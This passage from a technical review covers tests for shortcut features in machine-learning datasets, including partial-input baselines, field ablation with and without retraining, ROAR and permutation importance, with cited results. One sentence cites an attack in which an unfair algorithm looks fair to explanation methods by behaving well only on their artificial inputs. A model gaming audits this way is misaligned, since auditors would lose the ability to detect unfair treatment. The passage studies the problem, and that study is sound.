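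Replacing the paid workers with language models made the labels easier to predict from the hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. BERT's accuracy was between 86% and 96%. The language models often repeated phrases. For example, "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training pairs that GPT-4 produced. A simple classifier given only ten give-away words exceeded 60% accuracy on all three machine-written datasets, but with ten words from SNLI it barely beat the majority-class rate.

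A hypothesis-only model trained on the human-written sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than its 72% on SNLI. A cue can evidently still work on newly collected data if the new collection followed the same instructions. For a metadata field, testing on a second dataset from the same test network or hospital protocol is therefore a weak check for shortcuts.

### Why the model has to be trained

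*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* and the other studies above trained their classifiers, so the classifiers could learn the dataset's own regularities. Asking an existing large language model to answer with part of the input missing skips this training, so the model can only use what it already knows.

*SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lost 49 to 66 points when given only the hypothesis, and their F1 scores of 21% to 29% were below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artefacts. That would follow only if the models had first been trained on hypotheses from the dataset. If they were only prompted, the low scores show that their prior knowledge did not help them guess the labels.

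*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on text alone changed a model's scores on benchmarks of questions about pictures or video. The researchers used Qwen2-7B, a language model, and gave it only the text of the questions and answer options. Many benchmarks have only a test set, so they split it into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each question had an answer from a model that had not trained on it. They compared the resulting score with the same model's score before training.

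The untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, which is about the layout and contents of rooms shown in video, and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that need the picture. Random guessing gives about 25, so neither benchmark appears to have a shortcut. After training, the model scored 39.1 on VSI-Bench and 29.5 on MMStar. VSI-Bench generates its questions from templates, and its answers follow patterns that a model can learn without the video. For instance, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

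Training on the text alone barely changed Qwen2-7B's score on MMMU, a benchmark of specialist knowledge (34.2 before and 33.6 after). GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the picture, but such success seems to come mostly from what a large model already knows. A pretrained model has no such knowledge about a metadata field such as an address on a private network, so its performance on that field depends almost entirely on the training. Any split of network traffic should also keep each recording session within one part.

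A designer can use the results to repair a dataset. Brown and his co-authors used the answer patterns to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. A video model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1. The gap between the scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the smaller benchmark measures a somewhat different mixture of skills.

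### Code reduced to short sequences and word counts

Arp and colleagues ran a looser version of the test on VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects security flaws in source code. The dataset contains 39,757 snippets of code that handle memory buffers, and 26% are labelled vulnerable. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on three-token sequences, where a token is a word, number or symbol. The classifier's input recorded which sequences a snippet contained but not where they appeared.

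VulDeePecker scored an AUC of 0.984, and the linear classifier scored 0.986 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable snippet above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When both models raised false alarms on 2.9% of the safe snippets, VulDeePecker caught 81.8% of the vulnerable ones and the linear classifier caught 96.3%.

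This test discards the order of the code rather than a field, and three tokens in a row can still hold real evidence of a vulnerability, such as a call to a function that copies memory without checking its length. The result shows that a classifier can do very well on this dataset without relating distant parts of a snippet. Arp and his co-authors think VulDeePecker probably doesn't relate them either and merely combines special tokens. That is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, because two models can reach the same score in different ways.

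Arp and his co-authors also found that, because of how the dataset was created, some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. This is true of 115 of 116 buffers of size 32, 96 of 100 of size 1,024, and 24 of 26 of size 128. These sizes cannot account for much of the score, since they occur only 242 times in the whole dataset. The very common size 100 is in safe code 68% of the time, close to the 74% of all snippets that are safe. Exact size is a shortcut available in the raw data, but VulDeePecker couldn't have used it because its preprocessing replaces numbers with generic labels. Those labels do rank among the most important tokens when an explanation method traces the network's decisions, which is why Arp and his co-authors suspect that it uses artefacts.

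Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) went further in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* and discarded all of the code's structure. On three widely used datasets, they trained a classifier built from decision trees using only how often each word occurs in a function. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged).

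F1 needs its own version of the majority-class comparison. A classifier that flags every function has perfect recall and a precision equal to *p*, the share of functions labelled vulnerable, so

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The second column below applies this formula to the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset as a whole.

| Dataset | Flag everything | Word counts only | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
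| BigVul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking because word counts come within ten points of the best detector on a dataset where flagging everything achieves almost nothing. On Devign, the F1 comparison is nearly useless because flagging everything would do slightly better than word counts and almost as well as the best detector. Accuracy is more informative there, at 63% for word counts and 68% for the best detector, compared with 52% for always predicting the majority class. On DiverseVul, word counts failed. Risse and his co-authors suggest that this dataset may have fewer cues to exploit, but rightly add that the failure doesn't prove it.

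Their second argument doesn't depend on the word counts. Two of them examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and judged that 151 were. They could establish the flaw in each of the 151 only by looking at code outside the function, for example to see whether a caller could pass in a zero. They also took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, invented a context that would make the function vulnerable. If the function alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable, a detector that reads only the function must get its score from something else.

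This is stronger than a partial-input result because it applies to any detector that receives a single function, but it isn't conclusive. Code that isn't enough to determine whether a flaw exists may still make one more likely, and a detector could legitimately learn those odds. Risse and his co-authors say that they did not prove that the leading detectors rely on spurious features. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes some evidence about trained detectors from an earlier study, which linked language models' predictions to simple measures of code syntax.

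### Laboratory orders without their results

Whether a cue is a by-product is harder to judge in medical records than in these language and code datasets, where most people would agree that it is. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department*, used the records of 9,491 adults who came to a Seoul hospital with a fever to predict which patients would die or go to intensive care, as 4.6% did. One model's inputs showed only which laboratory tests the doctors had ordered. They consisted of 85 yes-or-no columns for the more common tests and a count of the rare ones, with no results, vital signs or ages.

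This model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), reached an AUC of 0.80 on patients held back from training. Adding whether each result was normal or abnormal raised the AUC to 0.88. Since 0.5 is chance, the orders alone achieved about four-fifths of the fuller model's improvement over chance. A bedside warning score that hospitals already use, based on signs such as pulse and breathing, had an AUC of 0.68. The three most important columns recorded orders for troponin, creatine kinase and a variant of creatine kinase, which doctors use to look for heart damage.

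An order is metadata by most definitions because it records what a doctor did, but it also reflects the judgement of someone who has seen the patient. Lee and his co-authors treat orders as a real signal and recommend using the model before results arrive, when it may be the best information on the computer. It is hard to call the orders a shortcut when the model is used for that purpose in that hospital.

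Test orders may mean something different at another hospital that wants to use the model. If its protocol requires troponin for every patient over a certain age, an order for it doesn't reflect a doctor's worry. The outcome may also depend on the habits of the doctors who order the tests, because admission to intensive care is partly their decision, and a team that orders many tests may also admit more readily. Lee and his co-authors tested the model only on a random 30% of patients from the same hospital, which can't reveal either problem. Removing the order columns from the fuller model would leave most of their information in place, because each result column has a "not reported" value that largely repeats it.

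The pattern of testing is informative in long-term care too. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the laboratory values of 3,905 patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict complications over the next two years. Its average AUC was 0.734, while a model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned reached 0.649. Doctors test sicker patients more often, so the researchers call the availability and timing of tests part of the signal. But they limited the main model's access to this signal by filling in missing values, so that it couldn't see which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. That seems a sensible compromise for a model meant for use in other hospitals, since blood chemistry should vary less between hospitals than test-ordering habits do.

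### From a sufficient field to a used one

A high partial-input score shows that the chosen fields are enough to predict the labels well, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the full input relies on them. Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples that contain a cue for cheating. A student who sees only the cue has to cheat, but one who sees the complete examples might still learn the task properly.

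The scores themselves put a limit on how far a full-input model can be copying the partial one. Since the full model can be right where the partial model is right on at most all of those examples,

$$P(\text{full right, partial wrong})\ \ge\ A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{partial}}.$$

Srikanth and Rudinger's two models differ in accuracy by 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21. On at least 21% of the test examples, the full-input model was right where the hypothesis-only model was wrong, so it was almost certainly using the premise there. On the 70% that the hypothesis-only model got right, the scores don't show which sentence the full-input model used. When Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises so that the right answer changed, the full-input model usually changed its answer to match. They describe partial-input results as warning signs that can raise the suspicion that a model ignores the context but can't confirm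 it.

Counting how often the two models agree also doesn't show whether the full model relies on the suspect field. Mathew uses agreement with the hypothesis-only model as a measure of bias, and reports that a modified training method reduced it from 49.85% to 45%. But a model that was always right would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the hypothesis-only model was right, which is 45.8% or 57.7% of the time, depending on which of Mathew's figures is correct. If it is 45.8%, a perfect model would show nearly all of the original agreement, and if it is 57.7%, the original model agreed less often than a perfect model would.

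Lübberstedt and colleagues' test of their cancer model gives a better clue to what a trained model uses. They scrambled which value belonged to which laboratory test but kept the number and spacing of the measurements, and the model's average AUC fell to 0.57. A model that relied mainly on how often doctors tested should have stayed closer to 0.649, the AUC that such information can support. But the scrambled values were also unlike any real patient's, which could have lowered the score by itself.

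## Removing fields, with and without retraining

Ablation removes the suspect fields and keeps the rest of the input, the reverse of a partial-input test. Removing the same field can produce very different losses depending on whether researchers test the existing model or train a new one without that field.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Let *f* be the original model, *D* the intact test set and $D_{-j}$ the same test set without field *j*. Let $f_{-j}$ be a new model trained without that field. If *A* is accuracy, test-time removal and a retraining test measure

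$$L_{\text{fixed}}=A(f,D)-A(f,D_{-j}),\qquad L_{\text{retrain}}=A(f,D)-A(f_{-j},D_{-j}).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the accuracy that retraining restores:

$$L_{\text{fixed}}-L_{\text{retrain}}=A(f_{-j},D_{-j})-A(f,D_{-j}).$$

When a field is removed without retraining, the drop in performance depends on how much the original model relies on that field. If the model is retrained without the field, the drop depends mostly on what the other fields contain.

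*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) calculates the loss from removing a field from a linear model, with and without retraining, using squared error instead of accuracy. Suppose the quantity to predict is $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$ plus noise, where each field has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Replacing $X_1$ with its average raises the original model's error by $\beta_1^2$, whatever the correlation. A new model trained without $X_1$ has an error only $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$ higher than the original's, because it shifts weight onto $X_2$. With $\beta_1=1.5$ and ρ = 0.9, the increases are 2.25 and 0.43.

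A substantial drop in performance after retraining without a field is also evidence that the original model used that field. If the original model had ignored it, that model would have done just as well without it, and the new training run could have found the same solution. But a drop near zero doesn't show that the original model ignored the field, because that model could have relied on the field alone.

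A corpus of fake and genuine news articles comes close to that extreme. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found that the two classes have no subject labels in common, so a model given only the subject field classifies every held-out article correctly. A simple linear classifier trained on only the title and body still reaches an F1 of 0.9935, so leaving out the subject field lowers F1 by at most 0.0065. Someone who ran only the retraining test might conclude that the field hardly mattered.

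### Unused code in authorship attribution

Authorship attribution identifies a program's author from habits such as layout and the use of syntax. Arp and colleagues studied it with 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming competition. The 204 authors all solved the same eight challenges, so a classifier can't identify an author by the problem the code solves.

The competition rewards speed, however, and most entrants paste a personal template of ready-made code into every file in case they need it, though often they don't. The unused code works almost like a signature within the competition, but an investigator can't count on finding it in programs written elsewhere.

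Arp and his co-authors built a tool that deletes unused code and used it to test two leading attribution methods. They first trained and tested each method on the original files. When they then cleaned only the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. After they also cleaned the training files and retrained, accuracy was 6% below the original for one method and 7% below for the other. It is unclear from the text whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but either way retraining recovered between 85% and 88% of the lost accuracy.

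The 6% and 7% losses show that the code the entrants used identifies them nearly as well as the complete files do. That code was also in the original training files, so the original models could have learned to rely on it much more than they did. The tool deletes only unused code and leaves any part of a template that a program needs, so the losses don't measure the effect of removing templates altogether. They also don't show that the retrained models would recognise the same authors outside the competition.

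The 48% loss is the evidence about the original models. Arp and his co-authors conclude that both methods focus considerably on the unused templates, but some of the loss may have another cause. Deleting unused code makes a file shorter and changes its overall statistics. For example, the number of times a keyword occurs per line can change even though the programmer's habits in the remaining code are the same. A retrained model has been trained on such files and can adjust to them, so the recovery after retraining may reflect both better use of the programmer's style and adjustment to shorter files. The three experiments can't separate these two effects.

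The original models' unfamiliarity with cleaned files probably doesn't explain most of the loss in accuracy. A cleaned file is still an ordinary program, and the models had presumably seen some files without a template, since not every entrant reused one. A further test could settle how much unfamiliarity contributes by replacing each template with the same amount of unused code that belongs to none of the authors, then running the original models again. If accuracy stayed low, the likely cause would be the missing template rather than the shorter file.

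### Newsgroup posts without their headers

Retraining restored none of the lost accuracy in a well-known text example, 20 Newsgroups. This dataset contains 18,846 posts from online discussion groups on 20 topics, and the task is to identify which group a post came from. Posts begin with header lines that list details such as the sender, the subject, the sender's organisation and the machine that sent the message.

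*Real world datasets*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, reports an F1 of 0.882 for a naive Bayes classifier trained on intact posts from four of the newsgroups and tested on later ones. Stripping headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts lowers F1 by 0.109, to 0.773. Stripping the training posts as well and retraining the classifier gives an F1 of 0.770, which is 0.112 below the original score.

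The type of classifier may explain why this result differs from the code example. Naive Bayes estimates each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in each group. A revealing header word doesn't reduce the weight of an informative word in the body, so the original classifier had missed little that retraining could recover. Most neural networks fit their weights jointly, and a cue that already classifies most examples can stop them from learning another, so retraining them without that cue might recover more.

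The loss of 0.11 isn't a clean measure of reliance on metadata, because the developers removed three kinds of text at once. They describe all three as having little to do with the topic. That is true of the sending machine's name, but the subject line and quotations from earlier posts often show what the discussion is about.

Some of the cues are clearly incidental to the topic. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a linear classifier's five most influential words for the atheism group include "keith" and "caltech". "Caltech" got in through details such as the email addresses of quoted people, including a contributor named Keith who wrote from Caltech. Neither word is in the top five after the metadata is stripped. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) examined a classifier that separated atheism from Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of its cues was the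 header word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of prolific contributors.

Published scores for the collection are hard to compare because researchers have used versions with different headers. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ* (2011) points out that an earlier result of 94.8% came from posts that still had the line naming the newsgroup, which is the label the classifier has to predict. The paper's own method scored 92.35% on a version that kept only the sender and subject lines. The methods differ, so the small gap doesn't show how much the earlier classifier relied on the newsgroup line.

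Removing a suspect cue can also lower a classifier's score on the original data but raise it on other data. In *FIND* (2020), people inspected the features that neural text classifiers had learned from 20 Newsgroups posts and disabled those that looked irrelevant, about 14 of 30 on average. Many of the prominent words for the atheism class were people's names. Disabling the features lowered F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on 20 Newsgroups but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate dataset about religion. These were internal features, not input fields, but the result shows that a lower score on the original data is a poor reason to keep a suspect cue.

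### Remove and retrain

Unfamiliar inputs are a much greater problem with images, because a photograph with most of its pixels missing looks like nothing in the training set. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to address this problem when evaluating explanation methods, which score each pixel by how much it influences a network's output.

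ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by an explanation method's importance scores and replaces a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images and tests it on the altered test images. If the explanation method is good, accuracy should fall steeply, and certainly more than when pixels are removed at random.

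Hooker and her co-authors argue for retraining because a fixed network's accuracy may fall when altered images differ from its training images, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Their random baseline shows how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks trained on the altered images scored 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

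Three common explanation methods, including the simple gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, appeared to work when tested without retraining. In tests with retraining, they did no better than random removal and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better than random removal.

A second demonstration used 16 columns of artificial data:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if } z>0.$$

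The label depends on *z*, which affects only the first four columns because the other entries of *a* are zero. The noise η affects all sixteen, and ε is small independent noise. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative columns first. A fixed linear model's accuracy soon fell, while retrained models kept their accuracy until informative columns were removed too. They took this as evidence that testing without retraining can make a completely wrong ranking of the columns look good.

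The formula suggests that the fixed model's loss was real, though. In the informative columns, the shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model fitted to all sixteen columns uses the other twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it. Those twelve columns contain no information about the label by themselves, but this model depends on them. A new model can cancel the noise using only the four informative columns. Whether the ranking was wrong depends on whether it was meant to describe the fitted model or the data.

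The main objection to ROAR as a test of a particular model is that the retrained network is not the one whose explanations are being evaluated. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed inputs. If accuracy holds, they argue, either the inputs were uninformative to the model or other inputs duplicated them. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that because ROAR measures a series of new models, it is more an indicator of how well an explanation method finds the important features of the dataset than of how well it explains the original model.

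*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes ROAR's poor ratings of explanation methods to the same gap between the features a model uses and those that could predict the label. ROAR is based on the assumption that removing the features a model uses will leave almost no information about the label. But a network may not have learned every useful feature, and a new network can learn the ones it didn't use. The paper also finds a problem with features that two classes share. If such a feature is stronger evidence for the other class, an explanation method can correctly give it a negative score. Because ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, this feature stays in the data and the new network can use it. The paper proposes keeping the top-ranked features instead, discarding the rest and measuring how much accuracy remains.

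Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) warns that if the removed pixels differ from image to image, the new model can learn the label from the pattern of removed pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that processing the importance scores in ways that add no information about the model can improve a method's ROAR results, and that blurrier masks tend to do better.

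Deleting a column from every row of a table gives the network no new cue, because every row changes in the same way. Covering scanner marks on X-rays may introduce one. If two hospitals put their marks in different corners and each mark is covered with a black box, the network can still tell the hospitals apart by the position of the box. Covering every corner in all the images would be safer.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

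Test-time removal requires only one trained model, however many fields researchers examine. Retraining without each of *p* fields in turn requires *p* + 1 models, including the one trained on all the fields, and repeating runs to average out chance differences multiplies that number. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

Gao and colleagues approximate the retrained model instead. They train a network once, replace field *j* with its average, and calculate a correction to the network's weights:

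$$\Delta\theta_j=\arg\min_{\omega}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i-h_\theta(x_i^{(j)})-\omega^{\top}\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x_i^{(j)})\Big]^2+\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i^{(j)}$ is example *i* with the field averaged out, $h_\theta$ is the trained network, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta h_\theta$ measures how its output changes with a small change in each weight. The method finds the weight change ω that best corrects the errors caused by the missing field, while the penalty λ keeps the change small. Finding ω is a linear regression, so it avoids another full training run. For wide networks and a large enough penalty, Gao and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

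On simulated data with four fields and 1,000 examples, the approximation took 0.6 seconds and retraining took 7.5 seconds, with similar accuracy. The time saving was smaller in a test with 220 ocean temperatures as inputs, where the approximation took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2. These networks had only two or three layers. On a larger image network, a single training step from the original weights nearly matched full retraining with a fifth of the computation, but the researchers have no proof for that method.

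Gao and colleagues treat test-time removal as an inaccurate estimate of the retraining loss. When they predicted winter rainfall in the southwestern United States from ten indices of ocean temperature, test-time removal gave two nearly interchangeable El Niño indices far more importance than retraining did. This overestimates what each index adds to the forecast, but it may still describe the network fairly, since the network could be relying heavily on both. They say test-time removal is best suited to assessing a variable's effect on a predictive model. Their faster method reduces the computation needed for the retraining test, but that test still doesn't examine the original model.

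As a compromise, Cai and colleagues propose freezing the original network's hidden layers and retraining only the final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. If a suspect metadata field were removed, the final layer could adjust to its absence, but the hidden layers couldn't learn new features. If accuracy recovered, the hidden layers must already have extracted information that could replace the field.

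### A production system that uses both tests

Pinterest, the image-sharing company, tests removing fields without retraining, which takes less compute, to decide which removals to test with retraining. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for finding inputs that its recommendation models can do without. The system is meant to cut costs, but its sequence of tests is also relevant to finding shortcuts.

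Each day FORTE tests the model currently in use without retraining it. It disturbs one feature at a time, by shuffling the feature's values or replacing them with a blank. Features that stay near the bottom of the ranking for long enough become candidates for removal. FORTE then disturbs sets of candidates together, because two features that can substitute for each other may both look unnecessary when tested individually. Engineers retrain the model without the most promising sets, then run the new models on live traffic alongside the existing one.

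The tests are ordered from fastest to slowest. With three million test rows, each additional disturbance takes 41 seconds, down from 45 minutes before Pinterest's engineers ran all the experiments in one pass through the data. Retraining typically takes days for each set of features. A live trial takes weeks and uses traffic that other teams want.

Testing features together gave very different results from testing them separately. In one ranking model that predicted whether users would open a closer view of an image, 189 groups of features had each passed the individual test. Their separate effects added up to a predicted 6.6% improvement in AUC if all the groups were disturbed, but the measured improvement was 3.1%. Disturbing the same groups lowered a related score, based on precision and recall, by 3.8% for predicting clicks through to a website, so a field that is useless for one output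 of a model can evidently matter for another.

The live trials also revealed a possible harm that had not appeared in earlier tests. For a search model with 111 features, Pinterest's engineers prepared sets of 32, 48 and 59 features to remove. All three sets passed the tests on the fixed model and after retraining, where accuracy changed by no more than 0.0011. In live use, none significantly worsened the relevance of search results, but removing 59 features harmed a secondary measure, so Pinterest removed 48. One failure among several measures and three trials could be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat a good retraining result on recorded data as proof that a field is safe to remove.

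A team looking for shortcuts would have to change FORTE's selection rule. FORTE removes features with little influence, so it would keep a shortcut on which the model relies heavily. The requirement that removal leave the offline score unchanged would also hinder the team. The edits in *FIND* would probably have failed this requirement, since they lowered the score by 0.025 on the collection used for training, even though they raised it by 0.068 on the other religion dataset.

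## Shuffled, duplicated and combined columns

Shuffling a suspect column avoids the unfamiliar blanks that deletion leaves, and it works well when the columns are unrelated. But metadata columns are often related, because a single fact about a recording can determine an address, a subnet and a port.

### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman proposed the method in 2001 for random forests, and it works with any trained model. Researchers measure the model's error on a set of examples, shuffle one column, run the same model again and take the difference. As Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it, the permutation importance of column *j* is

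$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here *f* is the trained model, $x_i$ is example *i* with label $y_i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the same example with a shuffled value in column *j*. The loss *L* measures how wrong a prediction is. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, dividing the sum by *N* gives the drop in accuracy. A single shuffle may give an unusually high or low result, so researchers usually average several.

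(Giles Hooker, the first author, is not the Hooker who introduced ROAR.)

For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the average score over all possible shuffles is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the column's weight and $\bar x_j$ its average. The 2 appears because a shuffled value and the value it replaces both vary around the average. The score depends only on the column's own weight and spread, so correlation with other columns makes no difference to it. More flexible models lack this property.

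### Two correlated columns among ten

Hooker and Mentch built a dataset in which they knew how much each column mattered. Ten columns, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, determine the quantity to predict:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\epsilon.$$

The noise ε was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the columns were independent in one version, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation parameter of 0.9 in the other. The researchers drew 2,000 examples at a time, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, and ranked the columns by permutation importance.

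When the columns were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, the linear regression still ranked the columns correctly, but the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have exactly the same effect on *y*. The forest and the network often ranked the correlated pair above $x_9$ as well. A tiny difference in scores can reorder tied columns, but ranking $x_1$ or $x_2$ above $x_9$ requires a larger error. In the linear case, scores grow with the square of the coefficient, so $x_9$ should score 44% higher than $x_1$.

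In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, counting up from the least important. Larger samples eliminated the overrating when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, where the average rank never fell below 5 even as the sample grew to 5,000.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the simulation and found the inflation in the random forest but hardly any in the neural network. The forest's average squared error was 0.12. The network's was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the formula almost perfectly. A network that has learned a simple formula can apply it even where it has no data, but real classification problems seldom have a formula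 that simple.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Hooker and Mentch attribute the inflation to extrapolation. If two columns rise and fall together, no training example has a high value of one and a low value of the other. Shuffling one of them creates many such examples, and the model's predictions for them can be arbitrary because it had no similar examples to learn from.

The researchers show the mechanism with two correlated columns, of which only $x_1$ affects the answer. Where there are data, a random forest's predictions correctly depend almost entirely on $x_1$. In the empty corners, each tree predicts the average answer from one of the two ends of the data, and which end it uses depends partly on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves examples into those corners, which changes the predictions and gives an irrelevant column a positive score. Neural networks' errors are less systematic. When the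 researchers trained 100 networks, the predictions differed much more in the empty corners than near the data.

Shuffling a column can create impossible inputs. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, list people who finished high school before they were born, residents of both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. In network traffic, shuffling could produce a connection whose largest packet is bigger than all its packets combined.

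A small example from Mase and colleagues shows how far a score can depend on such inputs. Three columns take the values 0 and 1, and the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs. Consider the function

$$f(x)=x_1x_2(1-x_3).$$

The function equals 1 only for the impossible combination, so its output on real data is always 0. Shuffling $x_3$ can turn a real (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 0) and change the output, which makes $x_3$ look important even though it never affects the output on real data. This weakness can also be exploited. Mase and colleagues cite an attack in which an algorithm that treats real people unfairly appears fair under two popular explanation methods, because it behaves well on the artificial inputs those methods create.

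The errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to house values around Boston, which have a variance of about 84. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, compared with about 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling to plausible values. For one house worth 8.8 on the dataset's scale, a related explanation method used a prediction of about −1,000. Of their three models, the random forest was the least affected on these data, although it had been the most affected in the simulation. The type of model is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether a shuffled score can be trusted.

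### Four alternatives

Hooker and Mentch compare four ways to keep the model on familiar ground:

- **Conditional shuffling** replaces a value with one that is plausible given the example's other columns, and leaves the model fixed.
- **Drop and relearn** deletes the column and trains a new model, as in the retraining test.
- **Permute and relearn** shuffles the column and trains a new model on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of columns the same.
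- **Condition and relearn** draws plausible values and then trains a new model on them.

In their simulation, all four gave much the same ranking, and all four lowered the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the two columns were correlated. For linear models the reason is visible in the algebra. Apart from constant factors and small errors, each alternative measures

$$\beta_j^2\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2,$$

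where $\delta_{ij}$ is the part of column *j* that the other columns can't predict. If another column is an exact copy, nothing is left over and the score is zero. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect.

The choice of method can change a practical decision. When a forest used 14 columns to predict hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but as quite unimportant under permute and relearn. Presumably a newly trained forest could get much of the relevant information about temperature from other columns, such as those for the time of year.

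Conditional shuffling requires an estimate of which values are plausible given the other columns. Borgonovo and colleagues convert every column to a bell-curve scale by ranking its values. They predict the suspect column from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the old ones if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, fits the columns. The procedure suits quantities such as packet sizes better than addresses or device names, which have no meaningful order.

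Statisticians disagree about whether a low score for a correlated column is a mistake. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the lower value as correct, because they want to know what a column contributes that the others don't. In their rerun of the simulation, the score they consider correct for $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when they introduce the correlation. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that the model still gives $x_1$ the same weight, so a measure of its effect on predictions shouldn't shrink. They propose adding up the effects of many small changes to a column, each made close to real data. That avoids most extrapolation for continuous quantities, but a yes-or-no field can't be changed by small amounts. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that switching to conditional shuffling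 changes what the score means, which is a good reason to decide what the score should measure before choosing the method.

Conditional shuffling also has a drawback specific to testing for shortcuts. If all the attacks in a collection came from one machine, a conditional shuffle would rarely create an attack from any other address, because that machine's address is the plausible value for anything that behaves like an attack. Ordinary shuffling does create attacks from other addresses, which the detector will face in use. It therefore matters whether an unfamiliar combination is impossible everywhere, like the high-school graduate who has not been born, or only missing from this collection.

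### TRIP, a test for unreliable scores

The alternatives take more work than ordinary shuffling, so it would help to know when they are needed. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for random forests. (The name stands for Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation.)

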